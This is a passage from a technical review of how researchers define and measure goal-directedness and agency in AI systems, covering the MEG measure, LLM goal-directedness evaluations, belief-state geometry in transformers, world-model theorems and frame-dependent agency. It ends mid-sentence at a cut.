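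Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Does it want to eat the cheese now or just to have it? Would being granted the legal rights to the cheese count as obtaining it? MEG gives two goals the same score if they lead to the same behaviour in the grid. The scores can differ when the behaviour does, but the higher-scoring goal may not be the one the system was meant to have. In CliffWorld, a policy optimal for a goal of four squares scored 18.9 for that goal and 35.4 for a better-fitting one. A researcher can make the question more precise by changing the environment, for instance by offering the mouse a second piece of cheese, but no available experiment will ever test every distinction. Psychologists face the same limit when they ascribe goals to people, and they can still rule out many goals.

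Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these models treat the agent as alone in a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese and the first moves away from it, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's rule, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. A researcher can still score the first mouse by treating the second's rule as a fixed part of the environment. That is reasonable if the second mouse never changes its rule, but not if it learns from the first.

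They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues would probably accept most of this, since they based MEG on Dennett's intentional stance. But how well a goal predicts a mouse's behaviour in a given grid is still a matter of fact, and two researchers who agree on the model should get the same number.

### Effort and ability in language models

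A mouse might go to the cheese only 80% of the time because it can't always see where the cheese is, or because it doesn't much care. If the model includes only the cheese's true position, the mouse's MEG is 0.19 in both cases. If the model instead treats the blurred view as what the mouse observes, a mouse that always follows that view scores 0.69. But a researcher would have to know about the poor eyesight in advance to model it this way.

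Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured ability separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If R is the average result a model achieves on a task, their score is

(R − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random),

where R_random is the result of acting at random and R_capable is the best result the model could achieve with the abilities it has. A score of 1 means that it makes full use of them. If the mouse's blurred view puts the cheese on the correct side only 80% of the time, 0.6 is the best average utility it can get, and its score is 0.6/0.6 = 1. If it always sees the cheese clearly, its score is 0.6/1 = 0.6.

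Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements have random errors of about 10%.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
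- Plan and execute: build those two towers, with a 20% chance at each step that a random action replaces the chosen one, and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

To estimate R_capable, they tested each part of a task separately. For information gathering, they asked a model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task, each time adding errors of the recorded sizes to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose the simulated towers average 17 centimetres, towers of two random blocks average 15, and the model's own towers average 16.6. The model's score is then (16.6 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.8.

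The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. All eight models are now far behind the best available, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

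Models' goal-directedness often did not match their success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to order when this was the only task, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

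The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Their order was also similar on two other tests, one of how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling and one of how many times it measured a block when that was its only task. Cronbach and Meehl looked for this kind of agreement between different measures before accepting that a test measured a real trait. The evidence is limited because all the tests involved blocks and each of the two extra tests had exceptions. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

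To test whether the models did worse on the larger tasks because they lose track in long conversations, the researchers took the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at information gathering when told to "really go for it", though it still fell well short of its estimated ability, and it did worse when told that its answer didn't matter. However, managing several steps at once may be a separate ability, which tests of the individual parts would miss. And if a model also makes little effort on the parts, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its goal-directedness score will be too high.

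The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief might stop measuring early because it is also pursuing brevity, so a low score does not mean that a model lacks goals.

### What a scale adds

Under the causal definition, a system either is or isn't an agent, and most frozen networks aren't. MEG scores how goal-directed a frozen policy is, so researchers can apply it to the networks they study. MacDermott and colleagues also criticize the discovery procedure of Kenton and colleagues because its result depends on how someone draws the model. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent only if the diagram includes separate variables for mechanisms. MEG is the same with or without those variables.

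A scale also allows more informative predictions. For example, the maze network has channels that track the cheese. If these channels serve only to direct it towards the cheese, erasing their contents should lower its MEG for cheese and leave its MEG for the top-right corner about the same or raise it. Researchers could predict that erasing all 11 channels lowers the score more than erasing one. With a yes-or-no test, they would detect a change only if it crossed the threshold.

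Measuring goal-directedness on a scale makes claims about it harder to refute. Almost any policy will have a positive score for some utility function, so claiming only that a network is "somewhat goal-directed" rules out very little. To make the claim testable, a theorist has to specify beforehand which goal is being scored and how high the score should be.

A MEG score also applies only to the situations in which it was measured. Two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores, because that move may take them to different parts of the environment. A score from the maze network's training mazes could not have settled whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner, since both goals predicted nearly the same moves there. If someone reversed the controls of a mouse with a fixed policy that always found the cheese, it would always go the wrong way but still score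 0.69. The version of MEG that allows negative scores would give −0.69, which at least shows that the mouse has failed to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG after such changes, but leave this to future work.

### Applying MEG to hidden states

The MEG calculation uses only a system's behaviour, so it gives no information about mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues thought that reverse-engineering a network might reveal which variables its goals concern, and that this knowledge would be more reliable in new situations. They hoped to apply MEG to interpretability by considering utility functions that take a network's hidden states (its internal activations) as input.

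Nobody appears to have published such a measurement. The closest work is probably the grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues, who used probes to decode a language model's map of its surroundings and checked whether its moves were optimal on that map. They cite MEG as a behavioural approach that their work complements, but they don't calculate it. They could compute the model's MEG for reaching the goal twice, first using the decoded map and then the real grid. If the model acts on the decoded map, the score for that map should be higher. This would be more informative than counting optimal moves, because the model's worst mistakes would count for more than its near misses.

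The theorem about next week and tomorrow implies that the hidden states of a network without memory would not reveal more goal-directedness than a complete behavioural analysis. The activations of such a network depend only on what it currently observes, so its decisions can affect its later activations only by changing the world. The score for the activations therefore cannot be higher than the score for the states of the world they depend on.

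Interpretability findings could show which goal to consider. A utility function over every possible state of a maze has a huge number of values, and many such functions would fit the network's behaviour about equally well. Researchers could instead allow only functions of the 11 cheese channels and see how much of the full score remains. If these few activations accounted for nearly all of it, and the same number of randomly chosen activations did not, that would be good evidence that the channels represent most of the goal the network's behaviour is directed towards. The result could easily be different, especially since the network often ignores the cheese and goes to the corner.

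## Theorems that predict what a network should contain

MEG scores only behaviour, but in a few cases theorists have derived in advance what beliefs, knowledge of the environment or preferences a network should contain.

### The shape of an ideal predictor's beliefs

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains its theory with a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. The source has three hidden states, one for each step in this cycle. Someone who knows the rule but starts reading at an unknown point has to work out the current state from the tokens.

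At first each state has probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. It was either the fixed 0, with weight 1/3 × 1, or the random token, with weight 1/3 × 1/2. The first explanation is twice as likely, so a 1 is now due with probability 2/3 and a 0 with probability 1/3. In general, if the row vector η holds the current probabilities and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the chances of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, the new probabilities after seeing x are

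η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the resulting distribution over hidden states is called a belief state. The reader of this source can only ever be in seven of them:

| Tokens seen | 0 due | 1 due | Random due | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
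| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Because the three state probabilities add up to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For other sources, the reader never becomes certain, and the points can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

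In three rows of the table, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the forecasts for the token after it differ. Training scores a transformer only on its next-token predictions, but a transformer that treated these rows alike would lose information that it needs one token later. Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that a well-trained transformer keeps such belief states distinct, and that the layout of its activations matches the layout of the points.

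### Finding the fractal

They tested this on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states, three tokens and a fractal set of belief states. They trained a transformer on its output, then recorded the 64 activations at the end of the last layer and calculated the correct belief state for every possible input. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of the activations that best matched the belief states, and the fractal appeared in it.

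Regression can produce a desired shape from unrelated data, so the researchers ran several controls. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. The fractal was also absent early in training and emerged gradually.

A network that stored only next-token forecasts would produce the same fractal for Mess3, because each belief state in this source has its own forecast. A second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ, gave a better test because many of its 36 belief states share a forecast. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between belief states in the network with the distances that the theory implies. R², the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, was 0.95 for the true belief states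 and only 0.31 for next-token forecasts.

However, this layout didn't appear in the last layer or any other single layer. It appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers. Their theory permits this, since a network's last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token, but combining layers also gave them more places to look.

The belief states could also have turned out not to be linearly represented. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a reason to expect linearity, which it uses to justify linear probes. The probability of any future observation is a weighted sum of the belief state's components, so a network that stores those components can compute its forecasts directly from them. But this argument assumes that the network already stores its belief state. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task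 perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, so it is a real finding that training produced one.

### Where the theory needed amending

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, each step building on the last, whereas an attention layer handles all the earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) looked at Mess3 transformers between the attention step and the feed-forward step. They also found a fractal there, but it differs from the one that the theory of ideal prediction implies.

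They explained it with a modified equation, in which the network starts from the belief it would have with no context and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only one in the context. The result can be far from Bayes' rule, as the 0, 1, random source shows. After the tokens 1 and 0, the 1 contributes a correction of (1/3, 0, −1/3) and the 0 contributes (0, 1/3, −1/3). Adding both to the starting point gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which isn't a probability distribution, whereas Bayes' rule gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). The rest of the network has to correct the difference.

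Piotrowski and colleagues wanted to explain an unexpected shape, so the shape itself is weak support for the new equation. But the equation also implies how quickly attention should fade with distance. For the source in their main example, each step further back should multiply a token's weight by 0.55, and the trained network's attention followed this closely.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) compared two predictions. They ran five hidden sources in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the separate sources. A network could track one joint belief about all five sources, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or a separate belief about each, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. Neither option loses information when the sources are independent.

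The theory predicts that accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations takes 135 dimensions for the joint form and 10 for the separate one. The trained network took 11, and a wider network with ample room for the joint form gave similar results. The five beliefs also lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the separate form lose information. The networks still dropped to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then expanded to more dimensions later if the noise was heavy. An ideal predictor would not have passed through this stage, so a theory of optimal prediction can't explain it on its own. The researchers also hypothesized that transformers are biased towards factoring.

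*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks also preserve the similarities between belief states when quantum mechanics is the natural way to describe the source.

The most awkward result for this line of research is that probes recovered belief states about as well from an untrained transformer as from a trained one. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states and fitted probes for the belief states. In the easiest case, the probes reached an R² of 0.925 on the trained transformer and about the same on one with random weights. In a harder case, the average error was 0.0246 with training and 0.0247 without, while a probe given only the last four tokens had a lower error of 0.0114.

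Even an untrained transformer carries information about recent tokens in its activations, and if those tokens nearly determine the belief state, a probe can estimate the belief state from them. This doesn't explain the 2024 results, where the error fell during training, but a high score is uninformative until someone has compared it with the scores from an untrained network and from the recent tokens alone.

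### Belief states in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models that had not been trained on such sources. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden processes. Thirty of these processes were designed for the study, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models had to infer the process from the prompt and also track its state.

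Linear probes recovered the belief states late in the prompts with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. In two of the four families of processes, the activations carried more information about the belief state than the next-token probabilities could account for. This surplus was larger for processes where the theory implies a larger one. This pattern is more persuasive than the high R² values, because prompts with only short-range structure also scored surprisingly well.

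Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief state implies, while inserting a random belief state had no such effect. But a belief state includes a next-token forecast, which alone may have caused the shift. It is still unresolved whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict well.

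The theory is much harder to test on ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) created a known hidden state by steering a language model along one of eight directions while it wrote, and moving the active direction step by step around a ring. A small transformer trained on the resulting text tracked the hidden direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached 0.41. So most of the score came from recognising the eight directions, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect knowledge of how they follow one another. In stretches before the first switch, where that knowledge is useless, the two networks did equally well, as the theory implies.

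*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes without knowing what they might stand for. Of 13 candidates, five passed a test of whether a point's position in the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does. One of these five, which seemed to concern grammatical person, also had the highest steering score, 0.419. Every other candidate that Levinson steered scored below 0.358, the highest score among randomly assembled groups of features. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right for natural text.

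### Whose theory this supports

The belief-state predictions come from computational mechanics, a theory researchers first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It concerns what any predictor must remember, whether or not it wants or chooses anything. These findings therefore don't count as successes for agent foundations merely because alignment researchers made some of them.

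They do bear on one part of it, Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent. For sources that researchers specified beforehand, the transformers come close to meeting its first condition, Bayesian updating, but they provide no evidence about the second, choosing the best action. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to systems that both act and observe, with belief states that depend on past actions and observations, so the two fields may come to share predictions.

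### What a capable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt study an agent that makes a single decision and knows how its environment has changed. They assume that the decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that determine the agent's utility, but that the best decision depends on them. They prove that if the agent chooses optimally under a large enough set of changes, its choices determine the full causal model of everything that influences its utility. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, where some variable happens to make no difference to expected utility.

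The proof recovers the model by finding the changes at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose a gardener decides each evening whether to cover some plants. Covering them is worth 1 on a frosty night and 0 on a mild one, and leaving them uncovered is worth the reverse. An experimenter wants to know p, the chance of frost under a clear sky. She tells the gardener that she will cause a frost with probability q, and will otherwise clear the sky and not interfere further. The chance of frost is then q + (1 − q)p, and the gardener should cover the plants when it exceeds 1/2.

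If the gardener starts covering them at q = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, so p = 0.375. If the experimenter makes the sky cloudy instead and the gardener switches at q = 0.4, the chance of frost under cloud is about 0.17. She has now learned from the gardener's decisions alone that cloud affects frost, and by how much. Real agents aren't optimal, but small departures from optimality make the estimates only slightly less precise. If the gardener may accept an expected loss of up to 0.05, she can infer from the first switch only that p is between about 0.34 and 0.41.

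Most agents do change their environment, and a robot is more likely to face new goals than new laws of nature. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for such agents. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. In each state, the probabilities of what an action leads to are fixed. The agent receives a goal of up to n steps and must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

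Here the experimenter asks either-or questions. Suppose a robot has to try a stiff door ten times, but must first go to a red or a blue mat. It succeeds if the door opens at most k times after it chose red, or more than k times after it chose blue. If the robot always makes the better choice, and goes to blue for k = 2 but red for k = 3, the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36 on each try. With 100 tries and a switch to red at k = 30, the range narrows to 0.296 to 0.306.

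For an agent that sometimes fails, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.22 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101. An agent that can carry out longer plans must have learned a more accurate model, even if it fails fairly often. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may have learned nothing about these probabilities, and the researchers prove that no method could extract them from its policy.

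They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. The 2025 proof requires an agent that sees the whole state. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), announces an extension to agents that see only part of it.

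These theorems clearly improve on the good regulator theorem of 1970. As Richens and colleagues point out, that theorem proves only that a certain kind of controller follows a deterministic policy. The policy could be to do the same thing in every state. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, but theorists who call such a policy a model are only relabeling it.

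### From the policy to the activations

The experimenter in these proofs never looks inside the agent. A table listing the robot's next move for every goal and history would contain the same information about the door, although no entry describes a door. So the theorems imply that a capable agent's policy encodes a model of its environment, but they don't show whether any activations represent that model, in what form, or whether the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit and see an advantage in it, because their method works without access to the weights.

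Searching the activations for a world model therefore can't confirm or refute the theorems, because an agent that met all their assumptions and had learned nothing about its environment would be a contradiction. The claim that a given network meets those assumptions can still be false.

Richens and colleagues also suspect that interpretability researchers use circular reasoning. To show that a network has a world model, researchers edit a representation and check that the network's behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues think this test assumes that the network adapts well to changes, which already implies a causal model. The objection seems too strong, since researchers can observe whether the network adapts, and sometimes it doesn't.

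Evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* cites a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a linear representation of the board in its activations. When they edited this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position, even for positions unlike those it had trained on. The theory of belief states can explain this. In a game with no hidden information, the board determines which moves can follow, so the belief state is the board itself. Probes of GPT-OSS-20B, however, decoded a blurred map, and patching a single layer never changed the model's move.

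An inaccurate or incomplete world model is compatible with the theorems. Their error limits are loose for agents that handle only short plans, and an imperfect agent need not have learned about rare events. A more useful experiment would extract one model from an agent's policy and another from its activations, then compare their mistakes. If both models made the same mistakes, the activations would probably hold the knowledge the agent acts on.

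### Preferences that fit a utility function

Coherence theorems are the oldest of these results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between gambles and assumed four things:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
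- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and maximised its average utility. Leonard Savage later derived the agent's probabilities from its choices as well.

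The usual argument that capable agents will satisfy these assumptions is that anyone who violates them can be exploited. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. This argument gives a reason to expect coherence, but it is not part of the theorem. A system may never meet anyone who offers such swaps, and its designers may not have corrected its preferences.

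The conclusion is also only about choices, so a coherent agent need not have any part that stores utilities. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign a utility function and beliefs even to a policy that acts at random, which doesn't show that the policy has learned anything.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether language models have coherent preferences. It collects a model's stated choices across many scenarios and checks whether a single utility function can account for them. It reports that the choices become more coherent as models become more capable, and describes this as the emergence of value systems.

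This result could easily have been different. If a model chose at random in every pair, its choices would be transitive 75% of the time with three options, but only about one time in ten million with ten. Gambles provide a further test. If the fitted utilities are 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, the model should prefer a 70% chance of A, with C otherwise, to a certain B, because the gamble's expected utility is 7. A model could rank A, B and C consistently and still fail this test.

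One objection is that a forced answer may not express a stable preference. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. A researcher who asks each question in both orders and averages the answers will find that the model chooses every option half the time. A utility function that gives every option the same value fits this result perfectly, so the model looks coherent and indifferent when it has no preferences at all. Researchers should therefore report how often answers stay the same when the order or wording changes before they fit a utility function. Richens and colleagues also cite tests in which most current systems violate the rationality assumptions, so coherence in one set of questions may not extend to others.

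Even stable answers have more than one explanation. People's written opinions are fairly consistent. Most people, for example, would rather save two lives than one. A model that became better at predicting such opinions would also give more coherent answers, whether or not the preferences it stated guided its actions. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to test whether the fitted utilities predict what the model does in tasks where its choices have consequences and nobody asks for its opinion.

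### Which predictions took a risk

The test of 10 against 242 dimensions is the best of these, judged by how risky the prediction was. Both numbers were written down before training, a network could have matched either, and few people without the theory would have guessed the number. The distances in the three-bit task are the second-best test. The Mess3 fractal is more striking than either, but a network that only predicted the next token well would have produced much of it.

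The result in *Utility Engineering* would be very unlikely if the model answered at random but quite likely if it imitated human opinion, so it is strong evidence against the first explanation and almost none against the second. The theorems about world models are proven, so experiments can't refute them. They become useful to an interpretability researcher when someone adds a claim about activations that could be wrong, such as that the world model recovered from a robot's choices will also appear, with the same errors, in a particular layer.

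## What makes a definition testable

A definition is testable to the extent that it fixes the choices an experiment requires before the experiment is run. To test whether a system has a goal, a researcher must decide which variables to measure, what to change, how to score the outcome and what to compare the score with. If the system is a neural network, the researcher must also decide which activations correspond to a word such as "goal", and whether the claim concerns the weights, a single run or the training process. Shai and colleagues left little room to argue about their result when they predicted 10 dimensions against 242, but most definitions of agency leave much more.

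### A mouse that always goes left

How goal-directed a policy appears can depend entirely on which variable the goal is about. Suppose a mouse always goes left. Cheese appears on its left or its right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. MEG, which compares the best goal-based prediction of a policy with a uniform guess, gives this mouse the lowest possible score when the variable is whether it gets the cheese, and the highest possible score when the variable is which direction it goes.

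Take the cheese first. The goal-based models are mice that go towards the cheese with some probability q, wherever it is. When the cheese is on the left, such a model gives the real mouse's move a probability of q. When the cheese is on the right, it gives that move a probability of 1 − q. The average log probability is therefore

½ log q + ½ log(1 − q).

This is largest at q = ½, where it equals log ½, or −0.69. At q = 0.8, for example, it falls to −0.92, because the model loses more when the cheese is on the right than it gains when the cheese is on the left. A uniform guess also scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG for cheese is −0.69 + 0.69 = 0.

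Now let the utility depend on the mouse's own move, with 1 for left and −1 for right. The models are mice that go left with some probability r, wherever the cheese is. Their average log probability is log r, which reaches its maximum of 0 at r = 1. The mouse's MEG for its own move is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The same calculation gives scores for other mice and for a third choice of variables:

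| Mouse | MEG for cheese | MEG for its move | MEG for its move and the cheese's position together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the utility function can reward a mouse for making exactly the move it makes in each situation. Every mouse with a fixed response to each situation then gets the maximum score, so the score measures only whether the mouse is predictable. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for this reason, it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Naming the variables in advance prevents a researcher from counting such a score as a success.

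A researcher can also miss a goal by leaving out a variable. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese when a lamp is green and away from it when the lamp is red, and each colour appears half the time. The mouse's MEG is 0 for the cheese alone and 0.69 for the cheese and the lamp together. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues point out that the goals of systems that take instructions are fully visible only when the variables include the instruction. A low score therefore means the chosen variables provide no evidence of a goal, but the system may still have one.

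### Changes, comparisons and objects

If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials, the mouse that always goes left scores 0.37 for cheese. A mouse that looks for the cheese and makes a mistake one time in ten gets the same score. When the experimenter goes back to placing the cheese equally often on each side, the first mouse drops to 0 and the second stays at 0.37. A definition that specifies which quantities to change, and to what values, can exclude habits that happen to fit a goal under one set of conditions.

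With a graded scale, a theorist must predict the size of an effect, so not just any effect counts as a success. Suppose she thinks that a mouse finds cheese by sight and goes straight to it whenever it can see it. If fog hides the cheese in one trial out of five and the mouse then guesses, it should reach the cheese 90% of the time, and its score should fall from 0.69 to 0.37. A score of 0.10 or 0.65 would count against her account, but she could claim success with either if the test were only whether the score fell.

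The baseline determines how much the theorist has to explain. MEG's baseline is a uniform guess, which gives no credit for chance but is easy to beat. The mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left, yet the rule "it always goes left" predicts its moves equally well without mentioning a goal. Orseau and colleagues set a higher standard by comparing agents with simple devices, because an explanation based on a goal then had to predict behavior better than a rule of that kind.

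Whether a claim is about a policy or a sample of its behaviour also matters. For the mouse that always goes left, the estimated MEG for cheese after a single trial is 0.69 wherever the cheese was. If the cheese was on the left, the best model always goes to cheese, and if it was on the right, the best model always avoids it. After two trials, the estimate is equally likely to be 0.69 or 0, which averages 0.35. The estimate approaches the true value of 0 only after many trials. An estimate from recorded runs is biased for small samples if researchers choose the best model using the same runs they score it on, although MacDermott and colleagues call such an estimate unbiased.

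Under the causal definition, a training process is usually an agent, but the frozen policy it produces usually is not. Evidence about a network's training therefore can't support the claim that the trained network is an agent.

### Four choices behind a claim of agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer makes first. They start from a definition that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and steers its experience in light of them. They argue that each condition depends on a choice:

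- Boundary: the observer has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one could count as part of the person or as part of the world. Similarly, one could draw the boundary of a learning algorithm around its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only around the network's last few layers. Some of the quantities that describe the agent, such as its optimal policy, change with the boundary.
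- Source of action: when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, falling is something that happens to the wall, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. To make this distinction exact, an observer needs a causal model, and the verdict can depend on which variables it contains. Kenton and colleagues say this about their own procedure for discovering agents.
- Goals: any system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. Every policy is also optimal for a reward that is always zero. The observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to say which goals are meaningful.
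- Adaptation: a policy that maps each observation to an action gives different outputs for different inputs, so one could call it adaptive. One could also call it fixed, because it always gives the same response to the same input. The observer has to say which changes in behaviour count.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency as a whole is relative to these choices, and they expect the same of any other reasonable definition. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

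The four parts of the argument are not equally troubling. Choosing a boundary mostly means choosing which system to talk about, and a person with a stick can do things that a person without one can't. The argument about goals is more serious because it applies even when everyone agrees on the system's boundary. But observers can exclude some of the trivial goals without relying on taste. MEG is zero for a reward that is always zero, and for anything else the system can't affect. It is also zero for the rock's supposed goal, as long as the rock has no options that would affect whether people take it for a rock.

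### Arbitrary claims and testable ones

Frame-dependence could mean that claims of agency are arbitrary, because whoever chooses the frame determines the answer. It could instead mean that these claims are incomplete until someone states the frame, and testable after that.

The argument establishes that the answer can vary with the choices. To establish that the answer is arbitrary, it would also have to show that there is never a good reason to prefer one set of choices to another. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they leave open how to select a frame and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a suitable principle. If it is, some frames are better than others.

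Speed is also relative to a frame. A passenger asleep on a train has a speed of zero relative to the seat and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both figures. Similarly, the mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for its own move, and two researchers who disagree about its goals should still agree on both scores. The comparison is limited because physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, while nobody has produced a general rule for converting claims about agency.

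Some answers also stay the same across frames. The mouse that moves at random scores 0 in every column of the earlier table, so a researcher who claimed that it was pursuing some function of its moves and the cheese would be wrong whichever of these variables they used.

To make a claim testable, a frame has to include something measurable, such as how much better a goal predicts the system's moves than a named alternative does. If the frame only says that a goal is meaningful when it is "useful", two people could apply it differently. Researchers also have to choose the frame before they see the results. Someone who tries twenty sets of variables and reports the one with the highest score has used the data to choose the frame, and needs new data to test the claim.

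### Matching an algorithm to a network

Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they claim that a network implements an algorithm, because they have to choose which activations correspond to which variables in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of objects. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁), then whether the second pair matches (B₂), and finally whether B₁ equals B₂.

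Researchers test for this algorithm with a form of activation patching. Suppose the first pair is two circles and the second is a star and a square, so that B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the answer is no. They swap the activations that supposedly carry B₁ for those from an input whose first pair doesn't match. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

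In a trained network, many neurons may carry B₁ together, and each may carry other information too. Researchers therefore use a reversible function, called the alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then convert everything back. Training adjusts the map to maximize the accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on this map, the test tells researchers almost nothing. Under five assumptions, some map matches any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that performs the task:

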